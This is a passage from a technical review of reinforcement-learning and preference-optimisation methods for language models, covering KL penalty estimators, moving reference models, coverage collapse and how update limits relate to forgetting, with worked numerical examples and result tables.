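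The average reward replaces the exact normalising term, β log E[exp(*r*/β)], which is never smaller than the average. If half the responses score 1 and half score 0, the average is 0.5, while the exact term is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.93 when β is 0.1.

Huang and colleagues prove convergence guarantees for this kind of loss and show that using the average has the same effect as adding a penalty. The penalty is β² times the square of the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, and it explains why the two-token policy stopped at 0.71 instead of 0.73. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls this kind of effect implicit regularisation, because the approximation regularises the policy without an explicit penalty in the loss.

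The alternative is to estimate the exact term from a group of sampled rewards, as the later methods OAPL and KARL do. With a β of 0.1 and half the responses correct, the exact term gives each correct response a target ratio of 2, the highest ratio they can all reach together. Using the average reward instead gives a target of 148, which they cannot all reach. The estimate of the exact term is biased in small groups, so a more accurate target requires more responses per prompt.

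### Are the updates more stable?

A squared loss grows with distance, so a token far from its target has a large effect on the update. APA reduces this effect considerably by using the logarithm of the probability ratio. If a token with an advantage of −1 has become 40 times as likely, PPO's clip does not act and PPO gives the token a weight of −40, while APA with a β of 1 gives it −4.7. If the advantage were +1, PPO's weight would be zero and APA's −2.7. In magnitude, APA's weight is smaller than PPO's in the worst case but larger where PPO's clip would have stopped the update. It has no upper limit, whereas DPO's weight never exceeds β.

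Errors in the advantage do more damage with regression than with PPO, because they change where the update stops as well as how strongly it pushes. Suppose a fault in the reward model turns an advantage of 0.5 into 10. PPO pushes 20 times as hard but still stops once the ratio reaches 1.2, whereas APA's target ratio rises from 1.65 to about 22,000. GRPO's normalisation would limit the error, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, but that still allows a target ratio of 14.

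β matters for the same reason. Halving β squares the target ratio, raising it from 1.65 to 2.72 in the first example. Zhu and colleagues count it as an advantage that APA has one main setting, β, while PPO has several, and adjusting β did let them trade reward against KL divergence directly. However, they had to raise it from 0.1 to 1 to stabilise training on Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model.

Methods that regress whole responses have a further problem with long responses. Over 1,000 tokens, a target log-ratio of 0.5 averages only 0.0005 per token. If the sampling and training software disagree randomly by about 0.02 on each token's log-probability, the total will typically be off by 0.6, more than the target.

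### The orthogonalised methods

Wang (2026), in *Orthogonalized Policy Optimization*, argues that methods based on the KL divergence learn too slowly once the model is confident, because their gradients saturate. The proposed method, OPO, replaces the KL penalty with a quadratic one. In practice it minimises

−ωΔ + (μ/2)Δ²,

where ω is a weight that grows with the advantage and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Completing the square turns this into (μ/2)(Δ − ω/μ)² plus a constant, so OPO is another regression of the log-ratio onto a finite target.

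The weight ω is an exponential, so it is always positive. Unless the code subtracts the average weight over the batch, every sampled response has a target above its current probability, however badly it scored. Wang describes this subtraction in the text but leaves it out of the published pseudocode.

A follow-up method, GOPO, uses the ratio ρ of the whole response instead of its logarithm. It maximises *A*ρ − (μ/2)(ρ − 1)², which peaks at ρ = 1 + *A*/μ. With an advantage of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the target is 1.5, close to APA's 1.65. CFPO's objective has the same form, but its penalty scales with the advantage, so its target is always 1 + ε or 1 − ε. GOPO's target can be negative. With the experiment's μ of 0.5, the only wrong answer in a group of six has an advantage of −0.83 and a target of −0.67. Wang replaces negative targets with zero, so nothing stops the probability of such an answer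 from falling.

The experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a verifiable reward. In the first experiment, the average training reward over the last 20 of 224 steps was 0.756 for OPO, 0.713 for GSPO, 0.686 for GRPO and about 0.67 for DAPO. GRPO led for the first 50 steps. These are scores on the training problems, so they don't show whether the model got better at other problems.

The second experiment used about a tenth of the training problems and tested the models on 100 harder ones.

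| Method | Training reward | Accuracy on harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.544 | 44% |
| DAPO | 0.548 | 44% |
| GSPO | 0.553 | 48% |
| OPO | 0.558 | 48% |
| GOPO | 0.555 | 47% |

The gap between 44% and 48% is four problems, which could be due to chance on a test of this size. OPO's accuracy fell from 50% to 44% during training, then rose to 48%. GSPO, which clips, did as well as OPO, so the result does not favour quadratic penalties over clipping. GRPO had the lowest training reward of the five, although Wang attributes its lower accuracy to exploiting that reward.

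Wang also reports larger gradients for OPO and GOPO as evidence that they avoid saturation. But gradient size depends on how each loss is scaled, and a larger gradient does not by itself indicate better learning. The GOPO paper has the same author as the OPO paper and reuses its results for OPO and the three baselines, so it adds one new run and does not replicate the earlier results.

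## What does a penalty towards a reference model hold in place, and should the reference move?

A reference penalty keeps the policy near whichever model is currently the reference. If the reference is always the starting model, the penalty limits total drift. If developers keep replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy, the penalty limits only the drift since the last replacement, and the policy can end up far from where it began. Moving the reference can speed up training and, in theory, prevent one serious failure, but it gives up much of the protection against a faulty reward model.

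The reference policy and the behaviour policy have different roles, even at the start of a run, when they are usually the same model. If training draws new responses before every gradient step, every importance ratio is 1, so the behaviour policy does not limit the update, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference.

### One example at two strengths

DPO is derived from the penalised objective. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference towards high-reward responses.

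Suppose the reference gives a plain answer with probability 0.95 and a padded one with probability 0.05, and the reward model scores the padded answer one point higher.

| Policy | Plain answer | Padded answer | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.9991 | 2.99 |

The padded answer becomes two and a half times as common under the strong penalty and comes to dominate under the weak one. These results are the same whether the padded answer is better or the reward model overrates long answers. The penalty limits good and bad changes equally, so choosing β means deciding how far to trust the reward.

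### In the reward or in the loss

For language models, PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the policy gradient treats it like any other part of the reward. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates it directly. Both estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and the results depend on the choice of estimator more than one might expect.

Let *w* be a sampled token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The common estimates are:

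- K1 = −log *w*
- K2 = (log *w*)²/2
- K3 = *w* − 1 − log *w*

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence. GRPO uses K3, which is never negative and usually varies less than K1. However, a correct estimate of the divergence may not give a correct gradient. Changing the policy changes both each token's log-ratio and how often the policy samples that token. Differentiating an estimate captures only the first effect, because the sampled tokens are already fixed.

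In this example, a position has two possible tokens, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives them 0.5 each. The table shows the average gradient of the penalty on A's logit. A positive number means minimising the penalty makes A less likely, which is the right direction here.

| Estimate and placement | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.222 |
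| K1 in the reward | 0.222 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.222 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy. Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference in this example. K3 in the loss does restrain the policy, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, from the reference to the policy. Tang and Munos call this a bug and describe the restraint as incidental.

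Reversing the divergence changes the policy that training produces. In the example of the plain and padded answers, a β of 0.1 on the reversed divergence leaves the plain answer with a probability of 0.094, about 110 times its probability under the intended penalty. With a β of 1, the padded answer gets 0.22 instead of 0.125. The same coefficient can therefore be stricter or looser, depending on how the divergence is estimated.

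Estimates of the KL penalty are simple to fix when the samples come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an estimate that has K3's value and K2's gradient. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces noise by using the divergence between whole next-token distributions instead of only the sampled token's probability ratio.

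### How much the wrong gradient matters

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with a verifiable reward. They tested the K1 and K3 estimators in both the reward and the loss, at four penalty strengths. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every strength. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward scored higher. At a β of 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

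Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients should be the default. Their results convincingly rule out the two unstable combinations, but the comparison between the stable ones is harder to interpret. Both used the same β, which doesn't guarantee equal drift, and a larger β lowered scores in both cases. K1 in the reward may therefore have scored higher partly because it restrained the policy less.

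Tang and Munos plotted reward against KL divergence instead. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics, also with a verifiable reward, and found similar curves for the correct gradient and for K3 in the loss. They suggest that the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference. The choice of gradient mattered much more when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it started far from. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

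K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss also differ in which divergence they count against each token. A penalty in the reward counts the token's own divergence and that of all later tokens. This gives the correct gradient for a whole response, because an early token affects what follows. A penalty in the loss normally counts only the token's own divergence. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) argue that this narrower penalty works better for long reasoning with reliable rewards.

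Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine and a verifiable reward. At each position, they calculated the divergence exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and estimated the rest from a sample. Average accuracy was 42.3% with the reversed divergence and 36.4% with the usual one, which caught up only when they added a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens. The reversed direction, which Tang and Munos call a bug, worked better here. Zhang and Ba note that it also kept entropy higher for most of training. This fits the two-answer example, where the reversed penalty kept far more probability on the less rewarded answer.

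### Protection against a faulty reward

In preference training, the penalty mainly keeps the policy producing text that the reward model can score reliably. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, often written by the starting model or a similar one. Its scores are less reliable for text unlike those responses, so the starting model is a sensible reference regardless of whether the penalty helps optimisation.

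Kwa and colleagues examined a limit of this protection in 2024. The penalty fails to protect if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity, while the error can grow much faster.

Suppose that, for responses from the reference model, the chance of an overestimate of at least *k* points falls as 1/*k*³. An overestimate of at least a million points then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces such a response once in every thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL divergence from it of 0.034. Its average score is 1,000 points higher, while the penalty would be 3.4 points even with a β of 100. Real quality has hardly changed, because 999 responses in 1,000 are the same as before.

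The same trick isn't worthwhile when errors are normally distributed. Exploiting an overestimate of ten standard deviations adds about 50 units of divergence for every 10 points gained, and larger overestimates add even more per point.

In practice, training would have to sample the extreme responses before it could reinforce them, and it would almost never sample one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. But the policy could reach them gradually through responses with smaller errors. Capping the reward is an easy defence. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL divergence of 0.034 can raise the average score by at most 0.13.

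### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Several recipes with verifiable rewards, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, omit the penalty. A checker leaves less to exploit than a learned reward model does, so the penalty's main benefit shrinks, but it still requires memory for a second model and holds back correct changes. For example, if the starting model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a correct answer earns 1 point, the best policy under the penalty with a β of 0.1 solves it only 69% of the time, however long training runs.

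The penalty can still help by keeping training stable. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when training all of a model's parameters. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, using stale responses because generation ran well ahead of training. Some runs without a penalty were unstable, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss kept training stable at a β of only 0.005. The rewards in both studies were verifiable, so the penalty probably helped more by preventing bad updates than by preventing exploitation of the reward.

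### Coverage collapse

A fixed reference can fail even when the reward is exactly right, according to Huang and colleagues in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They measure a model's coverage by the expected number of responses it must generate to produce one of the best possible, averaged over prompts. A model that gives a best response a sixth of the time needs 6 responses on average. Training may still not learn the best response quickly, even though a few samples from such a model are enough to find it.

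Their first theorem shows that training can instead take exponentially long. It concerns REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient on which PPO and GRPO build, with a single prompt. Each response has its own logit and the gradients are exact, so the slow training can't come from shared parameters or sampling noise. The theorem holds for learning rates up to 0.2 and for a penalty of any strength towards the starting model, including zero.

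Let ε be the acceptable gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible, with ε at most 1/64. By the theorem, some set of rewards and starting model have a coverage cost of at most 6 at first, but the cost grows during training to roughly exp(1/√ε), ignoring a constant in the exponent. The number of steps needed is at least proportional to that larger cost. Tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.0025 raises exp(1/√ε) from about 22,000 to 485 million. Average reward rises at every step while coverage worsens, so a developer watching the reward would see no sign of trouble until it stopped improving.

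A small calculation shows how this can begin. Suppose the best response has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1, the second best has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.9, and a hundred poor responses share the remaining 0.2 and have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.74. An exact gradient step changes each response's logit by the learning rate times the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. With a learning rate of 1, chosen to make the change visible, the best response's logit rises by 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052. The second best's rises more, by 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096, because that response is more probable. The step raises the average reward from 0.740 to 0.752 but lowers the best response's probability from 0.200 to 0.197.

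In the theorem's example, such losses build up until the best response has almost no probability. Recovery is then very slow, because the update to a response's logit is proportional to the response's probability. If that probability is one in a million, the logit moves by at most a millionth of the learning rate per step.

The fixed penalty doesn't prevent this, because β must be small for the policy to get within ε of the best reward. With a β of 0.01, a response that has become 1,000 times rarer than in the starting model gets a bonus of only 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07. The gradient then multiplies that bonus by the response's tiny probability.

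This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real training problems resemble it. Huang and colleagues expect the collapse to persist in practice because their example is so simple, but they don't demonstrate it in a language model.

### Small steps from a moving reference

Their remedy, approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), divides training into rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy becomes the reference. Training then approximately solves the penalised problem with a large β, which keeps the next policy close to that reference.

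In the plain-and-padded example, an exact solution with a β of 1 raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer from 0.05 to 0.125 in the first round. Later rounds raise it to 0.28, 0.51 and 0.74, and after ten rounds it reaches 0.9991, the same as after a single round with a β of 0.1. In general, *t* exact rounds at strength β lead to the same policy as one round at β/*t*. Resetting the reference after each round therefore adds intermediate steps but keeps the final policy no closer to the starting one than a weak penalty would. If each round is solved exactly, the probability of the best responses never falls.

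In practice, training solves each round only approximately, and errors can accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that the method still works if every round ends close enough, in KL divergence, to its exact solution. The final gap is then at most β log(2*C*)/*T*, where *C* is the starting model's coverage coefficient and *T* is the number of rounds. On most prompts, every intermediate policy also produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model did.

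With a *C* of 6 and a β of 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 249 rounds, and "most prompts" then means at least 80% of them. The permitted error per round is a KL divergence of about six billionths. That is far more precision than one could expect from the one to four gradient steps that Huang and colleagues describe as common practice. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so looser training may also work, though the theorem doesn't cover it.

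### What clipping and the penalty each contribute

Huang and colleagues apply the framework to simplified versions of known algorithms. They assume that the model's internal features are frozen, that training adjusts one layer of weights on top of them, and that the reward is a linear function of the same features. They also treat each response as a single unit.

Under these assumptions, the number of gradient steps needed by a version of PPO with resets and no clip grows roughly as 1/ε³. That is far fewer steps than plain REINFORCE needs on the example where it takes exponentially many. A strong penalty keeps the policy near both its reference and the round's target, where the gradient still points towards improvement. Drawing new responses at every step would keep the samples from going stale, but it wouldn't replace the penalty, because the policy could still lose the best responses.

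In this simple setting, the penalty already bounds the importance ratios, so a clip adds nothing to the guarantee. More complicated policies may have very large ratios, and a few samples can then dominate the estimated reward. Clipping limits their contribution, so the number of samples required depends on the clip interval rather than the largest ratio. Huang and colleagues conclude that clipping limits how many samples are needed, while regularisation controls how hard the optimisation is. Their result for clipping assumes that each round's optimisation succeeds, and they note that the clip could make this optimisation harder by putting kinks in the objective.

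One method sets the clip interval to fit the penalty, so a stronger penalty calls for a narrower clip. With the settings used, the interval runs from about 0.14 to 7.4, much wider than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2, and it applies to whole responses rather than single tokens. Developers therefore can't copy the numbers, but tuning the penalty and the clip together seems sensible.

Squared-loss methods also fit the framework if they measure the log-ratio relative to the latest policy. The table shows how the guaranteed costs grow as ε shrinks.

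| Method, with resets | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a clip | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| Kimi objective, average reward | 1/ε³·⁵ | 1/ε³·⁵ |
| Kimi objective, estimated normalising term | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ |
| REBEL, both responses from the latest policy | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |

The average-reward version needs more rounds, because only a stronger penalty can control its error, while the version with an estimated term needs more responses per prompt. REBEL needs neither the extra rounds nor the extra responses. These results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that REBEL is faster in practice.

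Huang and colleagues add that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse because it has the same best policy as the fixed-penalty objective. This is plausible but goes beyond their theorem, which covers gradient steps on the penalised reward, since training on two losses with the same solution can approach it along different paths.

### Resets and averages in practice

ProRL, a 2025 method for long reasoning runs, resets its reference periodically. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers do this because the penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates. Shah and colleagues, citing earlier work on asynchronous training, note that regular resets can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

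A moving average changes the reference gradually: at each update, the reference's parameters become η times their old values plus 1 − η times the policy's. Zhang and Ba analyse this near a point where the reward gradient and the policy's sensitivity to its parameters are both roughly constant. The lag between policy and reference is stable if αβλ is less than 1 + η, where α is the learning rate, β is the penalty coefficient and λ is the largest sensitivity. The lag oscillates if αβλ is greater than η.

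Their equations also show that replacing a fixed reference with a moving average limits the policy's speed instead of its distance from the starting point. If αβλ is 0.01, a policy with a fixed reference stops when it is 100 unpenalised steps away. With a moving average and an η of 0.99, the policy settles 50 steps ahead of the reference, and both keep moving at half the unpenalised speed.

In the search experiment, switching GRPO from a fixed reference to a moving average raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. The larger gain, to 42.3%, came from the better estimate of the divergence. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% with GRPO and 52.8% with Zhang and Ba's method. Zhang and Ba attribute this improvement to the moving average in one place and to both changes in another. They recommend updating the average every ten steps with an η of 0.99.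 At that rate, half the reference still comes from the starting model after about 690 training steps, so in a short run the average behaves much like a fixed reference.

TR-DPO (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) updates the reference model during DPO training. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets every margin to zero, so DPO's saturation starts over. With a β of 0.1, this reset multiplies the gradient weight of a pair at a margin of 50 by more than 70.

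Resetting the reference helps if the policy had stalled too soon, but it also exaggerates preferences. If 80% of judges prefer one response, the loss is lowest at a margin of 13.9. After a reset, the policy moves another 13.9 from the new reference. Its total margin over the original model then matches a 94% preference, and after a third round a 98% preference. Updating the reference gradually also tends to exaggerate preferences, but over more steps.

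### When the reward is imperfect

The case for resets assumes that the reward is accurate. Huang and colleagues define the best responses as those with the highest reward. If the reward model is faulty, a method that preserves access to those responses also preserves access to responses that exploit the model's errors. If the padded answer in the earlier example scores well only because of such an error, ten careful rounds of training are as likely to lead to it as one careless round.

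Giving up the starting model as a fixed reference does little harm when a correct checker supplies the reward, apart from raising the risk of forgetting. It is more serious when the reward is learned. In REBEL's three-round run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which used a new reference each round, scores fell after the first round. This shows that such a method can get worse with more training, but not whether a fixed reference would have prevented the decline.

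One possible compromise is to use two penalties, a strong one towards the latest policy and a weaker one, with coefficient β₀, towards the starting model. If each round reaches its exact solution, the process settles at the starting model's probabilities multiplied by exp(*r*/β₀). The strong penalty then affects only how far the policy moves in each round. None of the experiments above used this combination, and it would need a second reference model in memory. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model before each reset, so that the reward is reliable for responses like those of the new reference. This takes far more work than copying the parameters, but it addresses the reward's errors directly.

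## How are update limits related to forgetting?

How much a model forgets its earlier abilities seems to depend more on its total drift from the starting model, and on whether it learns from its own responses, than on the size of any one update. Limiting the size of each update does not by itself stop a model from forgetting.

In this research, "forgetting" usually means that a model trained for one purpose gets worse at others. It can also mean deliberate forgetting, in which developers train a model to stop producing something. Preference methods always involve some deliberate forgetting, because they lower the probability of rejected responses. This negative learning needs its own limit, since without one it can destroy abilities that developers wanted to keep.

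### A floor for negative learning

The simplest way to make a response less likely is gradient ascent on its prediction loss, which amounts to minimising log *p*, where *p* is the response's probability. This objective has no lower bound, because log *p* goes to minus infinity as *p* approaches zero. The gradient on a single token's logit is also largest when that token's probability is already near zero.

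Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, start from DPO's loss and remove the preferred response. With *q* for the response's probability under the reference model and *b* for the coefficient that DPO calls β, the loss becomes

(2/*b*) log(1 + (*p*/*q*)^*b*).

This loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it with respect to log *p* gives the weight on the gradient of the response's log-probability:

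2(*p*/*q*)^*b* / (1 + (*p*/*q*)^*b*) = 2*p*^*b* / (*p*^*b* + *q*^*b*).

The weight starts at 1, the same as for gradient ascent, and fades as *p* falls.

| *p*/*q* | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimisation, *b* = 0.1 | Negative preference optimisation, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0.18 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

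A ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ is less extreme than it looks. A 200-token response reaches it when each token has become about 11% less likely.

DPO's weight shrinks in the same way if the preferred response keeps its reference probability. But if likelihood displacement makes both responses 10¹⁰ times less likely, the margin is still zero, and DPO keeps pushing the rejected response down as strongly as it did at the start. With a *b* of 0.1, the same fall in probability would reduce the weight in negative preference optimisation to 0.18.

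Like DPO's weight, though, the new one starts at full strength even for a response that the reference model would practically never write.

Negative preference optimisation also slows the policy's movement without stopping it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under their method. For example, if a single logit starts at 0, a probability of 0.5, then 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 1 move it to about −1,000 under gradient ascent and to about −8 under negative preference optimisation with a *b* of 1. A logit of −8 already means a probability of about 0.0003, so the extra movement under gradient ascent adds almost nothing to forgetting. In a language model, such movement would also change the parameters that produce other text.

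### Collapse on a forgetting benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned about all the authors and tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen those authors, so the researchers used a statistical test to compare it with a model trained only on the remaining authors. They counted forgetting as meaningful if the p-value was above 0.05.

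When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. For 5% and 10%, its forgetting score never reached 0.05 before collapsing. Its general performance also fell, and it began producing repeated words or gibberish. Stopping early would have helped, but the right moment varied. Negative preference optimisation reached a plateau and stayed there. Its KL divergence from the starting model on the forgotten questions levelled off, while that of gradient ascent grew very quickly.

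The fading weight was not enough for the harder tasks. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only the version with a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the authors to be kept, forgot meaningfully while preserving most of the model's general performance. Up to a point, giving the retain loss more weight also improved forgetting, perhaps because it kept sentences fluent while the facts in them changed. The model could forget 50% or 90% of the authors when the retain loss was weighted 5 or 12 times as heavily as the forgetting loss.

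These experiments removed facts and used no preference pairs. They are good evidence that training a model to make text less likely is dangerous with no limit on how far the probability can fall, but DPO differs in that it also trains the model toward a preferred response.

### A forgetting term in supervised fine-tuning

Unbounded gradient ascent can still be useful if it is weak and brief. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) add it to supervised fine-tuning in *Forgetting* to deal with low-quality training text. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on a separate sample and score each token by how much its loss fell. Training then raises the probability of the highest-scoring 70% of tokens and lowers that of the other 30%.

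The loss on the low-quality tokens has no lower bound and no fading weight. Its only special limit is a coefficient that rises from zero to about 0.25 over one pass through the data. The learning rate falls to zero over the same period, so their product peaks halfway through, at about 6% of the highest learning rate.

For a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 46.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, 48.4% when training ignored the worst 30% of tokens, and 52.2% when a forgetting term made those tokens less likely. Accuracy was 49.6% when the forgetting term had a small constant coefficient. Taheri and colleagues chose the coefficient's range based on performance on the same benchmarks, which probably inflated the result. Performance fell considerably when they treated 60% of the tokens as low quality, because the forgetting term then removed useful material too.

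### Drift on the new task predicts damage

The most direct evidence on drift and forgetting as damage comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

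Shenfeld and colleagues compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised training. Because a run can forget less simply by learning less, they trained dozens of language models with different settings and looked at the best trade-off each method achieved between the new task and six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised training reached similar skill only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, and it showed the same trade-off in larger models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

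To find out why, they designed a small experiment that they could run hundreds of times. They trained a network to classify pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In the second stage, any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, which meant that many different policies could be perfect. The researchers measured forgetting on the clothing pictures and tested which quantities predicted it. The figures below are R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explained.

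| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model to the new one | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from the new model to the starting one | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in parameters, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

In the language models, KL divergence measured on the new task was strongly related to forgetting (R² = 0.71), though it left about 29% of the variation unexplained. Developers can calculate this divergence without knowing which old abilities are at risk. Parameter changes were only weakly related to forgetting, which suggests that learning rates and gradient-norm clipping control forgetting only indirectly.

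The small experiment also tested the effect of KL divergence separately from the choice of algorithm. Suppose the starting model gives an even digit the labels 0, 4 and 8 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives odd labels the remaining 0.4. The closest policy that is always right keeps the proportions among the correct labels, which gives 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.51. A policy that always answers 0 is just as accurate, but its divergence is 1.20. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the closest correct policy as an "oracle" to supply labels for supervised training, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training therefore usually causes forgetting because its labels are far from what the model would produce, not because of the training method itself. This test has been done only on the small network because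 nobody can calculate such an oracle for a real language task.

### Learning from the model's own responses

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar result with more models and different tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown number puzzle, and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two safety tests. The supervised models were trained on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is a small improvement.

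| Model and trained task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

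The GRPO runs updated the model immediately after each round of sampling, so clipping never took effect. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for the Llama models trained on instructions. Chen and colleagues also tried plain REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's advantage estimates. It caused almost no forgetting on knowledge and Countdown, but on instructions it caused more forgetting than GRPO and less learning. They conclude that the protection against forgetting comes mainly from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current model.

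Shenfeld and colleagues also found that on-policy data reduces forgetting. On the science questions, they compared two on-policy methods, one of which used only correct answers, with supervised training and with SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO's but without a reference model. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting than supervised training. SimPO caused about as much, even though its loss saturates as DPO's does. The researchers had first tried raising the probability of correct answers and lowering that of incorrect ones, but this was unstable, as the gradient ascent experiments would suggest. Saturation apparently made it possible to train on a fixed set of negative examples but didn't preserve the model's other abilities.

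The two groups differ on how much the KL divergence explains. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the divergence and the drop across their runs with the two smallest models. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on knowledge questions, had a divergence of 39 and a drop of 34.6 points when it learned from answers it had generated before training. With the larger model's answers, it had a higher divergence, 48, but a smaller drop, 28.9 points. The correlation pools tasks whose responses differ greatly in length and relies on 100 examples for each estimate of the divergence. This low correlation weakens the claim that KL divergence fully determines forgetting, but GRPO still had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every comparison.

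Training on the model's own earlier answers caused heavy losses, even though keeping only the correct answers gives the always-correct policy closest to the original model, the same target as the oracle in the digit experiment. Chen and colleagues generated just five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones for two epochs. The model probably memorised those answers instead of learning the distribution behind them, which would explain why it ended so far from where it started. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced the forgetting to little or none. Training on somewhat stale data can therefore still protect earlier abilities, which helps because sampling before every step takes a lot of compute.

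### Does this carry over to preference rewards?

Neither group trained on preference rewards, which may protect less against forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always pass. If the starting model already succeeds 30% of the time, that policy's KL divergence from it is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. A reward model gives nearly every response a different score, so without a KL penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. If the starting model gave that response a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, the divergence is 50.

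Training on a model's own responses, or on-policy data, evidently does not guarantee that the model keeps its earlier abilities when the reward can keep moving the policy away from its starting point. In Çağatan and colleagues' comparison of clipping with a smooth penalty, the clipped model became clearly worse at following precise instructions, even though it learned from its own responses with a learned reward and a reference penalty. Chen and colleagues also found in a simulation that a model trained with reinforcement learning began to forget when the target was far from anything the starting model did.

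### Adding one preference after another

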